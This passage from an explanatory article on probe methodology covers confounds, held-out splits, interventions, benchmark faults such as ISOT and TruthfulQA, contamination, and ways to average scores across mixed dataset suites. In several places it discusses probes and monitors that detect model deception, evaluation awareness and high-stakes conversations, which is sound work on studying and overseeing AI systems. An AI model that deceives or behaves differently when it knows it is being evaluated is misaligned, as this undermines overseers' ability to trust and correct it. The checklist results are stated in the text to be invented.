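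### Held-out templates and topics

A researcher can avoid the problems of a random split by setting aside whole templates, topics or scenarios for testing. Choo and colleagues kept all eight requests from each scenario together and reserved five of their 25 scenario domains for the test set, including healthcare appointments and airline support.

If a probe scores about as well on a new template, it doesn't depend on features specific to the old ones. It may still depend on something all the templates share, as truth probes depended on close association. The held-out material should therefore differ in the suspected confound and preferably reverse its correlation with the label, as negated statements do.

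A drop in a probe's score on the new material is hard to interpret. If a ceiling probe also scores poorly there, the original training data may not be the cause. But the ceiling probe needs the same checks as any other probe, because the new material can have confounds too.

### Examples to which the question doesn't apply

Most probes can only output labels that assume the concept is relevant. For example, a probe trained only on true and false statements will give a truth score to a shopping list. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* that restricting the labels in this way can also result in a probe doing only part of its task.

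In one study, researchers tested models that process both images and text, using diagrams of coloured shapes connected by arrows, with a letter on each shape. One probe had to predict the colour of the shape marked "A" from the activation for a small patch of the image. This should require identifying which shape is "A" and then its colour. But in pilot experiments, the probe reached 100 per cent accuracy on some patches by using the colour visible there, without determining whether the patch belonged to "A". The researchers found shortcuts for all 11 properties they tested, including some that used shape and position.

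To solve this, Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of diagrams without an "A" and labelled them "not applicable". A red patch could now appear in a diagram labelled "red" or in one labelled "not applicable", so colour alone no longer determined the answer. They report that this resolved the problem. When they moved "A" to the other side of the diagram, the patches from which the probe could read the letter's colour moved with it.

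A text probe for whether a user is angry could be trained with added messages in which the user calmly quotes someone else's angry email. If the probe labels these users as angry, it is detecting angry language. The added examples block only the shortcuts that appear in them, and they need to resemble the other examples in every respect except the one that makes the question inapplicable. If all the diagrams without an "A" had fewer shapes, for instance, the probe could learn to count shapes.

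### Interventions on activations

None of the checks so far shows whether the model uses what the probe detects. Testing that requires an intervention. Yoshida and colleagues took the patches from which a probe could read a property better than chance and replaced their activations with an average over all images and positions. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random patches. On questions about the shape of "A", accuracy was 47 points lower with the selected patches replaced than with random ones replaced in the middle layer of the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL 8B, and 56 points lower in the last layer.

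A test can show no effect for trivial reasons. The model answered questions about an arrow's direction correctly only 54 per cent of the time to begin with, where guessing gives 50, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. For the number of arrows, the probe beat chance at every patch in most layers, so the selected and random sets were identical there and the difference was zero. When Yoshida and colleagues selected only the best half of the patches, a difference of 15 to 22 points appeared in every layer except the last.

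Replacing an entire activation also removes everything else it contains. The patches showing "A" hold its letter, colour and shape, so the drop in accuracy shows that the model needs those patches but not which of their features it needs. Changing the activation only along the probe's direction is more specific, but Belinkov describes conflicting results from studies that did this. In one, using a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations improved its performance on tests of subject-verb agreement, and the researchers concluded that probes can find features the model uses. In another, removing properties that probes could read easily did not always make the model's predictions much worse, so the researchers concluded that probes don't always find such features.

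Models use confounds, so even a strong, specific effect from an intervention doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, for example, intervening along a direction for likely text changed the model's answers about truth. An intervention is more informative on inputs where the concept and the confound should push the output in opposite directions.

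### A worked checklist

Suppose a shop wants a probe that reads its support assistant's activations and detects refund requests that the shop's policy allows. The prompt contains the policy (refunds within 30 days) and a customer's message, which names a product and says how many days ago the customer bought it. A language model has written ten messages for each of 40 products. The policy allows all ten refunds for 20 of the products and none for the other 20. The researcher could apply the checks below in order, from least to most effort. All the results are invented.

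1. Check the labels. They follow from the number of days, so the researcher recomputes them and corrects nine of the 400. If this step were impossible, high scores in the later ones might only mean that the probe reproduces the errors.

2. Choose the split with the help of a control task. With a random split, the probe scores 97 per cent. The researcher then gives each product a random label, shared by its ten messages, and a new probe trained on these labels scores 95 per cent. Evidently the probe can recognize products, so the 97 per cent is worthless. The researcher now splits by product, repeating the split so that every product is in the test set once. The control probe falls to about 50 per cent and the real one to 87. Memorized products no longer explain the score, but a confound shared by many products could.

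3. Train a text-only baseline on the same split. Bag-of-words scores 81 per cent, and its most heavily weighted words include "sorry" and "realize". The language model had made customers apologize when they were late. The probe must be right on at least 24 of the 76 messages that bag-of-words gets wrong, which leaves plenty of room for it to be following the apologies.

4. Build a crossed test set. For each of 40 new products, the researcher writes one message for every combination of label and tone.

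| | Plain message | Apologetic message |
|---|---|---|
| Refund allowed | 95% | 55% |
| Refund not allowed | 55% | 95% |

The average is 75 per cent, and the pattern shows that the probe relies heavily on apologies. The researcher rewrites the training messages so that tone no longer predicts the label, then retrains the probe. The retrained probe scores 85 per cent on another 40 products, with no combination below 80.

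5. Test paired opposites. The researcher takes 100 messages from customers who bought something 45 days ago and changes only the policy, from 30 days to 60. The refund is now allowed, but the probe gives the allowed version the higher score in only 54 pairs. It has learned to detect recent purchases, which were the same as allowed refunds as long as the policy never changed. The researcher therefore varies the policy in the training data and includes recent purchases under the 30-day policy and very old ones under the 60-day policy, so that the number "60" doesn't reveal the label. On new products, the retrained probe ranks 82 of 100 pairs correctly.

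6. Add examples to which the question doesn't apply. Some customers mention a recent purchase but want a repair. The probe labels 70 per cent of these messages as allowed refunds, because it has never seen a message that wasn't a refund request. After the researcher adds similar messages to the training data under a third label, the figure on new ones falls to 6 per cent.

7. Intervene on the activations. When the researcher adds the probe's direction to the activations for requests that the policy doesn't allow, the assistant approves 58 per cent of them instead of 10. Random directions of the same size raise the figure only to 12 per cent. The direction clearly affects the decision, but it could represent willingness to agree with the customer. The researcher therefore asks the assistant whether each request is past the deadline. Adding a direction for allowed refunds should make it answer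 "yes" less often, while adding a direction for agreement should make it answer "yes" more often.

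## Are established benchmarks free of these faults?

A benchmark that other people published earlier can still have confounds, and some popular benchmarks have serious ones that took years to find. Such benchmarks do have clear advantages over a dataset written to test a new probe. Nobody designed them to suit that probe, other teams have reported results on them, and their users have had time to find their faults. Researchers can still choose which benchmark to report, but they can't adjust its wording until their probe succeeds.

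### Memorized words in edge probing

Edge probing is a family of grammar tests from 2019. The probe receives a vector for one word or phrase, or the average of the vectors for two, and predicts a grammatical label without access to the rest of the sentence. For example, it labels "Barack Obama" as a person, or predicts whether "Barack Obama" and "he" refer to the same individual. Out of context, the word "Met" in "The Met is closing soon" could be a noun or a verb. If a probe labels it correctly from its vector alone, the model has presumably stored information about the context in that vector.

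As a baseline, researchers run the same probe on a random encoder, an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Probes on the random encoder often scored almost as well as probes on the pretrained model, even though the random encoder has learned nothing about English. Critics concluded that edge probing measures what the probe can learn rather than what the pretrained model encodes.

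In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) traced much of the problem to the data. They examined 17 datasets for ten tasks and found that many test items also occur in the training data. Even a random encoder gives the same word similar vectors each time, so a probe can memorize that "Google" is an organization.

They therefore removed every test item that a simple memorization rule could solve and scored the same probes on the rest. The table shows the scores for linear probes on BERT. The original scores are calculated from the filtered scores and the percentage drops in the paper.

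| Task (dataset) | Items the rule solves | Pretrained, all items | Random, all items | Pretrained, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 90% | 94% | 63% | 80% | 26% |
| Names of people, places and organizations (CoNLL 2003) | 87% | 97% | 83% | 88% | 54% |
| Type of grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 87% | 53% | 79% | 34% |
| Whether a grammatical link exists (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 69% | 66% | 64% | 63% |
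| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56% | 23% | 55% | 22% |

On the names task, the pretrained model's lead over the random encoder grew from 14 points to 34. The confound had hidden a real difference by raising the baseline, whereas most confounds in probing make a finding look stronger than it is. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoder lost a larger share of its score than the pretrained one, and in eight of those the share was more than twice as large.

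The memorization rule is a little unclear. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define it as covering test items that appear in the training data with only one label. They also tried a second rule, which guesses a label based on how often each one appeared with the item in training. The second rule should solve every item the first does, since an item with only one training label allows only one guess, but its reported share of solved items is lower on every dataset. The first rule may instead count any test item that appeared in training with the same label, even if it also appeared with others. Either way, the remaining items are much harder to solve by looking up a memorized word.

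This filtering was bound to hurt the random encoder, because its vectors mostly encode word identity. Probes on the pretrained model still score about 80 per cent on parts of speech, which is more informative because they must be using something beyond memorized words. That may not be grammar, however. Pretraining gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe could give an unfamiliar word the same label as the familiar words whose vectors are closest.

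The task of detecting whether a grammatical link exists is an exception, probably because of the probe. A linear probe on the average of two vectors can only add up a separate score for each word, so it can't judge whether two particular words belong together. With a small neural network as the probe, the filtered scores were 87 per cent for the pretrained encoder and 80 per cent for the random one. In another dataset, which tests whether phrases refer to the same thing, the answer to 78 per cent of test items was "no". Scores on that dataset rose after filtering until Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers.

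### What the neighbouring words reveal

Even without repeated items, a probe can use another shortcut. A person can tell that "Met" is a noun in "The Met is closing soon" from the words "The" and "is". If the vector for "Met" records those two words, the probe can learn to infer the part of speech from them, even if the model has never computed it.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how well a word's vector encodes the neighbouring words. They trained small neural networks on 43,124 examples from the English Web Treebank to predict a nearby word, out of 8,282 possibilities, from that vector. The table shows the accuracy at BERT's best layer.

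| Word to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% |
| Previous word | 51.2% |
| Two words away | 24.2% |
| Three words away | 14.7% |

In BERT's input layer, where the vectors don't yet include context, accuracy was only 6 to 12 per cent. These figures probably understate the useful information, because a probe that can't identify the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word.

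Kunz and Kuhlmann call this alternative explanation, that the probe learns its task only from the identities of neighbouring words, the context-only hypothesis. They argue that researchers who claim to find linguistic structure should be able to reject it, and that the usual baselines don't allow them to. Random labels test only memorization, and the input layer has no information about the neighbours. A random encoder does mix in some context, but a pretrained one may just record the neighbours better. The wider gaps that Ray Choudhury and Kalra found after filtering are therefore compatible with the context-only hypothesis.

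Limiting the training data doesn't reliably show whether a model encodes grammar either, even though a probe should need few examples to find grammar that is encoded directly. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict the type of grammatical link, probes on BERT's input layer did better than probes on its sixth layer with up to 1,024 examples. The probes seem to have learned easy cues first, such as the word "the". With ELMo, writing each input vector twice, which adds no information, put the input layer ahead of a contextual layer for up to 2,048 examples.

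None of these experiments shows that probes rely only on neighbours. The hypothesis is most convincing for parts of speech, where adjacent words often determine the answer, and less convincing for links between distant words, which the vectors record poorly. A direct test would use sentences in which the nearest words suggest the wrong label. Such sentences are uncommon in ordinary text, so researchers would probably have to write them, which would make a self-constructed dataset the better choice.

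### A fake-news corpus that identifies the publisher

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a widely used benchmark for text classifiers, and found a more obvious fault. The corpus contains 21,417 real news articles and 23,481 fake ones. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it, although checking whether a news story is true normally requires evidence from outside the article.

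All the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The label therefore records who published an article. Verma found several features that give it away:

- Each article has a subject field, and no subject occurs in both classes. A classifier that saw only this field reached an F1 of 1.000 (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles flagged).
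- The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones.
- With an ordinary random split, 19.4 per cent of test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

Removing all of these barely helped, as the score of a simple word-frequency classifier only fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Trained on only 543 articles, it still scored 0.933, and it scored 0.926 with the thousand most useful words deleted. Real articles contained more agency conventions, such as "said" and weekday names, while fake ones contained web phrases such as "featured image", and a shortcut spread this widely is almost impossible to remove from a dataset.

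Verma then trained three classifiers on the whole corpus and tested them on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. LIAR statements average about 18 words and ISOT articles about 400, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure. But a probe trained on ISOT to detect truth could also fit its training labels by learning Reuters style, and testing on a random split of ISOT would not reveal this.

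The many earlier results on ISOT did little to expose the problem, since simple and advanced models all scored near the top and this looked like agreement. Verma reasonably treats the similar scores as a warning sign, because a task that requires judging the truth should separate simple models from advanced ones.

### A benchmark repaired and audited again

TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, has had more scrutiny than most. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple procedure could in theory answer 79.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the questions. For instance, it can rule out two options that mean the same thing, because neither can be the only correct answer.

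TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they chose the incorrect answers by hand to match the correct ones in format and length where possible. In September 2026, *Judging by the Cover* tested this version with six surface features of the answers, including length, amount of hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A classifier given only these features, without the question, was right 68.9 per cent of the time. One reason is that 25 per cent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of false ones. On part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented answers, the same features reached an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because of answer length.

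The audit also produced a cleaned subset with 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the surface classifier's AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. The ranking of 14 language models hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.915), so the shortcut may not have mattered much for comparing models that answer the questions directly.

Cleaning the benchmark mattered more for classifiers trained on the answers, as probes are. The researchers had a language model generate a test set in which false answers have the features typical of true ones, and then verified it by hand. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27 per cent on this set after training on the full benchmark and 45 per cent after training on the cleaned subset. Five of the nine kinds of classifier improved significantly. The Llama classifier's second score is still below chance, which suggests that the cleaning didn't remove every misleading cue.

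### Benchmarks in the model's training text

Language models learn from web text, which may include public benchmarks. This overlap is called contamination. Braun (2026) explains in *Excess Separability* that it covers exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, their source documents and discussions of the benchmark. A model trained on the answers can get an inflated score.

Familiarity can raise a probe's score by helping it tell true statements from false ones, but only if the model has read one kind more often than the other. If web pages repeat a question with its correct answer but never with the wrong ones, for example, familiarity is confounded with truth. The same could happen in a test of evaluation awareness, where the model may have read the benchmark questions many times but never the user messages.

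It is unclear how readily a probe could use this signal. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) proposed a linear probe to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Braun reports that it reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts. However, the texts in the training data were older than the others, and earlier work had shown that a classifier could separate the two groups without using the model. When both groups came from the same dataset and researchers had added one group to the training data once or twice, the AUROC was only 0.540 and 0.519.

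Braun's own tests used stricter controls and also found no clear sign of contamination. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for differences between the texts. Braun leaves open whether models have a direction for familiarity. A famous benchmark may also appear in training text far more than twice, so these results don't rule out an effect.

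Researchers can look for contamination without a probe. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* describes two checks on the Situational Awareness Dataset. In one, each model continues a question from its first 60 per cent, and a close match to the real ending suggests memorization. The other compares each model's perplexity on the benchmark with its perplexity on held-out text, since memorized text should be unusually predictable. Neither check is likely to catch a model that has read only a paraphrase.

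Haller and colleagues found that familiar wording can raise a probe's score even without contamination. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which they confirmed is closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in the OLMo models' public training text. But translating statements into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation. A new dataset has an advantage here only while it is new and its wording is unusual. Later models may train on it once it is published.

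### Borrowed labels and unclear items

A benchmark's labels may not measure what a researcher wants a probe to detect. MASK's labels, for example, record whether a model's reply contradicts the belief it states when asked separately, but such a contradiction doesn't establish an intention to deceive. TruthfulQA includes false answers because people believe them, and a model trained on human writing may have picked up the same beliefs. A probe that accurately detects the model's beliefs would then disagree with some of the labels, which are correct about the world but are the wrong standard for that probe.

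Older collections also contain items without a clear answer. One TruthfulQA question asks whether more than 20 per cent of Americans have passports, which depends on the year. Suppose a share u of a benchmark's items are so unclear that any probe is right on half of them, and the probe's accuracy on the clear items is s. Then

score = (1 − u)·s + u/2

If u is 20 per cent and s is 90 per cent, the score is 82 per cent. The same probe would score 90 per cent on a self-constructed dataset with only clear items. It works equally well on clear items from both datasets, but a reader might take the eight-point difference to mean that the probe had learned a quirk of its author's dataset. The researcher could discard the benchmark's unclear items, but this brings back some of the freedom to choose that the benchmark was supposed to remove.

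### Which faults are likelier in which datasets

Origin affects the kind of fault to expect more than the number of faults.

| Fault | Self-constructed datasets | Established benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Data that suits the new probe | Likelier, because the same people design both | Less likely, though researchers can still pick a favourable benchmark |
| Confounds from a template or text generator | Likelier, because many items have one origin | Less likely in natural text |
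| Confounds from the source of each class | Common when authors combine existing collections | Common when the classes come from different publishers or websites |
| Overlap between training and test items | Usually variants of one scenario | Usually repeated words or duplicate documents |
| Items in the model's training text | Unlikely until publication | Likelier, especially for popular benchmarks |
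| Labels that don't fit the concept | Likelier when the authors can't verify the concept, as with deception | Likelier when the labels served another purpose |
| Unclear items | Less likely, because authors can leave them out | Likelier |

A dataset adapted from an existing benchmark can have faults of both kinds. If a language model rewrites benchmark questions, the new versions may carry the generator's style, and the probed model may still have seen their content in training. Old benchmarks also need to be checked. The faults in ISOT were easy to find once someone trained a classifier on the subject field, and a new dataset that has passed such a check may be a safer test than an unchecked benchmark.

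## How should results on self-constructed and established datasets be compared?

Self-constructed datasets and established benchmarks tend to have different faults, so many researchers test a probe on a mix of both. They often summarize the results as one average, but which of two probes has the higher average can depend on how many datasets of each kind are included.

### One suite, two possible winners

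Suppose researchers compare two methods, A and B, on six datasets they built themselves and two established ones. The scores are AUROCs.

| | Six self-constructed | Two established | Average over the eight datasets | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.863 | 0.775 |
| Method B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.785 |

Averaging over datasets gives the self-constructed group three quarters of the weight, and A wins. Giving each group half the weight makes B the winner. If w is the weight of the self-constructed group, A's lead is

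0.10·w − 0.12·(1 − w)

which is positive when w is above about 0.545. With two established datasets in the suite, and assuming the group averages stay the same, A wins if the researchers add three or more datasets of their own and B wins if they add one or two. An extra template dataset takes little work, so the researchers largely control this number.

Pooling all the items gives a third result. If each self-constructed set has 200 items and each established one has 2,000, the self-constructed sets make up only 23 per cent of the pool, and B scores higher, at about 0.75 to 0.68.

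None of these weightings is neutral. Weighting the two groups equally treats two benchmarks as worth as much as six other datasets, whatever the quality of either group. A weighted average makes sense if the weights reflect where the probe will be used and the researchers fix them before seeing the results. Otherwise they should report the two groups separately. Readers can then see that A is better on the researchers' own data and B on the two benchmarks, and draw their own conclusion if they care more about one group.

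### Hard datasets and failed transfer

Both methods score lower on the established datasets. Either the probes' directions don't apply well there, or the datasets are harder for any probe. A ceiling probe, trained on part of the target dataset and tested on the rest, helps to tell these apart. The share of attainable performance is

(transfer score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

One way to compare results on self-constructed and established datasets is to rescale each probe's AUROC so that 0 means the probe does no better than guessing and 1 means it does as well as a probe trained on the target data. Suppose probes trained on the target data average an AUROC of 0.97 on the self-constructed datasets and 0.75 on the established ones. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the rescaled range of 0 to 1 corresponds on average to AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.97 on the self-constructed datasets and 0.5 to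 0.75 on the established ones.

| | Share on self-constructed | Share on established |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.45/0.47 = 0.96 | 0.10/0.25 = 0.40 |
| Method B | 0.35/0.47 = 0.74 | 0.22/0.25 = 0.88 |

B's score falls from 0.85 on the self-constructed data to 0.72 on the benchmarks, but its share of what is attainable rises. If that share had stayed at 0.74, B would have scored only 0.69, so the lower ceiling explains its whole drop. With an unchanged share, A would have scored 0.74 on the benchmarks instead of 0.60. About 21 points of A's 35-point drop therefore come from the lower ceiling and 14 from failed transfer.

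The ceiling probe should have the same design as the probe it is compared with, and both should be scored on the same held-out items. A ceiling probe's score on its own training items is useless, because the probe may have memorized them.

### When the share misleads

Dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If the transfer score has a standard error of 0.03, the share has a standard error of at least 0.06 when the ceiling is 0.97, 0.12 when it is 0.75 and 0.60 when it is 0.55. In the last case, the true share could easily be 0 or 1 when the estimate is 0.4. When the ceiling is close to chance, researchers should report the two scores without the share.

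The ceiling can also be too low if the target dataset is small. A ceiling probe trained on 60 texts may do worse than a transferred probe trained on 8,000, which would give a share above 1. This would show only that the ceiling probe needed more data.

A ceiling that is too high is harder to notice. The ceiling probe is trained on the target dataset, so it can use that dataset's confounds. Suppose a probe that uses only the concept can reach at most 0.75, but the ceiling probe reaches 0.95 by also using text length. A transferred probe that uses the concept as well as possible and ignores length then gets a share of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. This looks like a partial failure, although the probe is doing what the researchers want. A text-only baseline trained on the same part of the target dataset can help detect this problem.

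Scores below chance usually indicate a reversed correlation and give negative shares. These shouldn't be hidden by averaging, since shares of 0.6 and −0.6 average to 0, the same as if the probe had guessed on both datasets.

### The gap-recovered measure

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a related measure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentions "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers tested whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts would still detect the correct answer on Bob's. They built 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight base models on each, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

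In their most demanding test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They reported the performance gap recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers, measured against the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. Averaged over datasets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probing method recovered 75 per cent of the gap between them, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

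The two measures have different zero points. A share of 0 means guessing, while a gap recovered of 0 means doing no better than a probe that follows Bob's errors. This matters little on average, because the average floor of 0.53 is close to chance, but it can matter a great deal on single datasets. For squaring numbers, the floor set by Bob's errors was 0.26 and the ceiling was 0.82, so a probe that guessed would have recovered 43 per cent of the gap. The best method recovered 75 per cent, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.68 and, with the same ceiling, a share of only 0.56.

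The ceilings differ too. The ceiling probe of Mallen and colleagues is trained on Alice's prompts rather than on the transferred probe's test data, and it reads the last layer, while the transferred probe reads an earlier one. It is a reference point rather than an upper limit, and some of their results are above 1.

Their measure becomes unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. In the dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93. Logistic regression scored −0.93, although this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85 and a share of about 0.8. In a dataset about book authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64 to two decimal places, and scores ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. Mallen and colleagues explain that the models had trouble learning Bob's errors on these datasets, so his answers differed little from Alice's. For capitals, Bob's rule was to name the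 largest city in a region, which is often the capital.

To reduce this problem, they averaged the AUROCs first and then calculated a single ratio. This is equivalent to averaging the separate ratios with each dataset weighted by its gap, so a dataset with almost no gap hardly counts. But in a mixed suite it can bring back the problem with pooling, because datasets with high ceilings get the most weight. In the invented example, this method gives a share of 0.87 for A and 0.77 for B. A again scores higher, mainly because there are six self-constructed datasets with high ceilings. Researchers should therefore calculate the share separately for each group.

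### A real mixed suite

Marks and Tegmark call their eight template datasets "curated" and the three they adapted from other people's work "uncurated". The adapted datasets are harder, and some of their claims are ambiguous, badly formed, or about things the model is unlikely to know.

| Dataset | Group | Origin of the statements | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Curated | Template filled from a public list of cities | 1,496 |
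| Cities, negated | Curated | Same statements with "not" | 1,496 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | Curated | Same statements, combined | 1,500 |
| Two city statements joined by "or" | Curated | Same statements, combined | 1,500 |
| Spanish vocabulary | Curated | Template filled from a word list | 354 |
| Spanish vocabulary, negated | Curated | Same statements with "not" | 354 |
| "Larger than" | Curated | Template filled with numbers | 1,980 |
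| "Smaller than" | Curated | Template filled with numbers | 1,980 |
| Companies | Adapted | Azaria and Mitchell's collection | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Adapted | Written by GPT-3, labelled by people | 4,450 |
| Factual recall | Adapted | True and false versions from an earlier dataset | 31,960 |
| Likely text | Control | Generated by LLaMA-13B, with no truth labels | 10,000 |

The control doesn't belong in an average of truth scores. Eight of the remaining 11 datasets are curated, so an average over datasets mostly reflects those. But the adapted datasets contain 78 per cent of the items, and the factual recall set alone contains 66 per cent, so an average over items would mainly measure performance on sentences such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish."

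The eight curated datasets also come from only three sources: cities, vocabulary and numbers. Averaging by source instead of by dataset gives the curated and adapted groups equal weight, because each has three sources. This is perhaps the most defensible average for this suite, but it still combines results that answer two different questions.

The paper reports accuracy for each pair of training and test datasets, so readers can group the results themselves. An early version also averaged some of the results. For probes trained on city statements and their negations, average accuracy on LLaMA-13B was 73 per cent with logistic regression, 84 per cent with contrast-consistent search and 86 per cent with the difference of averages. These averages are reasonable for ranking the three methods on that suite, but readers can learn little from them about any one method. If an average of 86 per cent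 covered all 11 truth datasets, the probe could have scored 86 per cent on both the curated and the adapted sets, or 95 per cent on the curated sets and 62 per cent on the adapted ones.

Marks and Tegmark also include a ceiling, logistic regression trained on the test dataset itself. They describe it as an upper bound for a linear probe, although another linear probe could do slightly better because logistic regression doesn't directly maximize accuracy. Readers need this ceiling to judge results on the adapted datasets. If a transferred probe and the ceiling both have low accuracy on the common claims, training on cities didn't cause the failure.

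A low ceiling there could still have several causes. For the false item "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous", the model may not have learned the fact, may parse the wording wrongly, or may represent the statement accurately but in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some labels are also debatable. Marks and Tegmark kept only claims on which the human labellers agreed, but one of these is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true. A ceiling could also be too high, for example if openings such as "Contrary to popular belief" appeared more often with one label than the other.

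They also make transfer easier by subtracting each dataset's own average activation before applying a probe, which removes any overall shift between datasets. When a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, this centering tends to put the threshold midway between the two groups. They say that many of their training sets didn't determine a good threshold, and they leave that problem to later work. The accuracies therefore measure how well a direction transfers. A monitor that has to judge one statement at a time, without a balanced collection to average over, might do worse.

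### Outside texts with familiar labels

McKenzie and colleagues separated the two kinds of data more cleanly. They trained their high-stakes probes only on generated text and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' reports, social media posts about mental health, prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on generated test data. On the six outside datasets, the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, averaged 0.916. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the probe's share of attainable performance above chance on the outside data was at least 0.83, calculated from the averages.

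The generated texts differ in length from those in the outside datasets, averaging 99 tokens compared with 23 in the collection of harmful prompts and 804 in the tool conversations. The team trained a classifier on word frequencies in the generated data, and it did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets. So the probe's success there doesn't come only from vocabulary that signals high stakes in the generated texts.

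Individual words can still mislead the probe. It classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but its classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". That word was also one of the most predictive in a bag-of-words classifier trained on the generated data.

The labels are much less independent than the texts, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data using the same prompt. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one. They give two reasons to trust the labels anyway.

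The stronger one is a comparison with human judgement. The paper's main contributors rated 20 texts from each dataset, with two people rating every text. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87 per cent of labels and with each other on 78 per cent. This gap is what one would expect if each person departed from GPT-4o's label independently 13 per cent of the time, since two such people would agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or 77 per cent, of texts. If the raters had shared a standard different from GPT-4o's, they should have agreed with each other more often than that. However, the samples are small, and the raters had defined the concept. For the harmful prompts, agreement was only 75 per cent with GPT-4o and 58 per cent between people.

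The other reason, that the labels correlate with some kinds of dangerous behaviour, is weak. In tests of deception by language models, the correlation was positive on some datasets, absent on others and negative on one.

The team also removed texts from the outside datasets if GPT-4o rated them as ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where a monitor can't skip ambiguous conversations.

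Four of the six datasets had a development split, which the researchers used to choose the attention probe and the prompts for the language models they compared it with. The other two, on mental health and harmful prompts, were not used in development. The probe did better than every competitor except Llama 3.3 70B on the harmful prompts, but worse than all of them on the mental health posts. Its errors included false alarms on short posts such as "What's the schedule?" The two most independent datasets therefore support opposite conclusions about how the probe compares with other methods, and the average of 0.916 does not show this.

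An experiment with target data helps to explain the drop from 0.99. For the four datasets with a development split, the team continued training the probe on texts from that split. As few as 32 texts raised its average AUROC, and more texts raised it above that of the best prompted language model. The activations therefore contain useful information that the original probe didn't use, and at least part of the drop came from imperfect transfer rather than the difficulty of the datasets. Some of the gain may come from learning features specific to each dataset.

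The comparison between the probes and a prompted language model is less clear, because the paper gives two different average AUROCs for each prompted model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's 0.916. For Llama 3.1 8B, they are 0.877 and 0.916, so whether prompting beats the probe's 0.887 depends on which figure is right.

### Four patterns of scores

When researchers report scores for the two groups of datasets separately, each score can be high or low. A score is high here if it is well above the text-only baseline and close to the ceiling.

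A probe that scores high on both self-constructed and established datasets may detect the concept, but the datasets may also share a confound or a source of labels. A truth probe, for example, could rely on how closely the terms in a statement are associated, both in template statements about cities and in Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies. High-stakes probes raise a similar doubt because both kinds of dataset have labels from GPT-4o. More datasets of the same kind wouldn't resolve these doubts, but researchers could test the probe on data that reverses the suspected confound, as negation does for association, or have people outside the project label a sample.

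A probe that scores high on self-constructed data and low on benchmarks is usually suspected of having learned the self-constructed dataset's template. That explanation fits if the ceiling on the benchmarks is high and the probe is far below it. If the ceiling is low, the benchmarks may contain unclear items or facts the model doesn't know. Even if the ceiling is high, the benchmark's labels may record something other than what the probe was built to detect. For example, a good detector of strategic deception could do badly on MASK, whose labels record contradictions, while a ceiling probe does well by learning to predict those contradictions. If accuracy is low but AUROC is high, only the threshold has failed to transfer.

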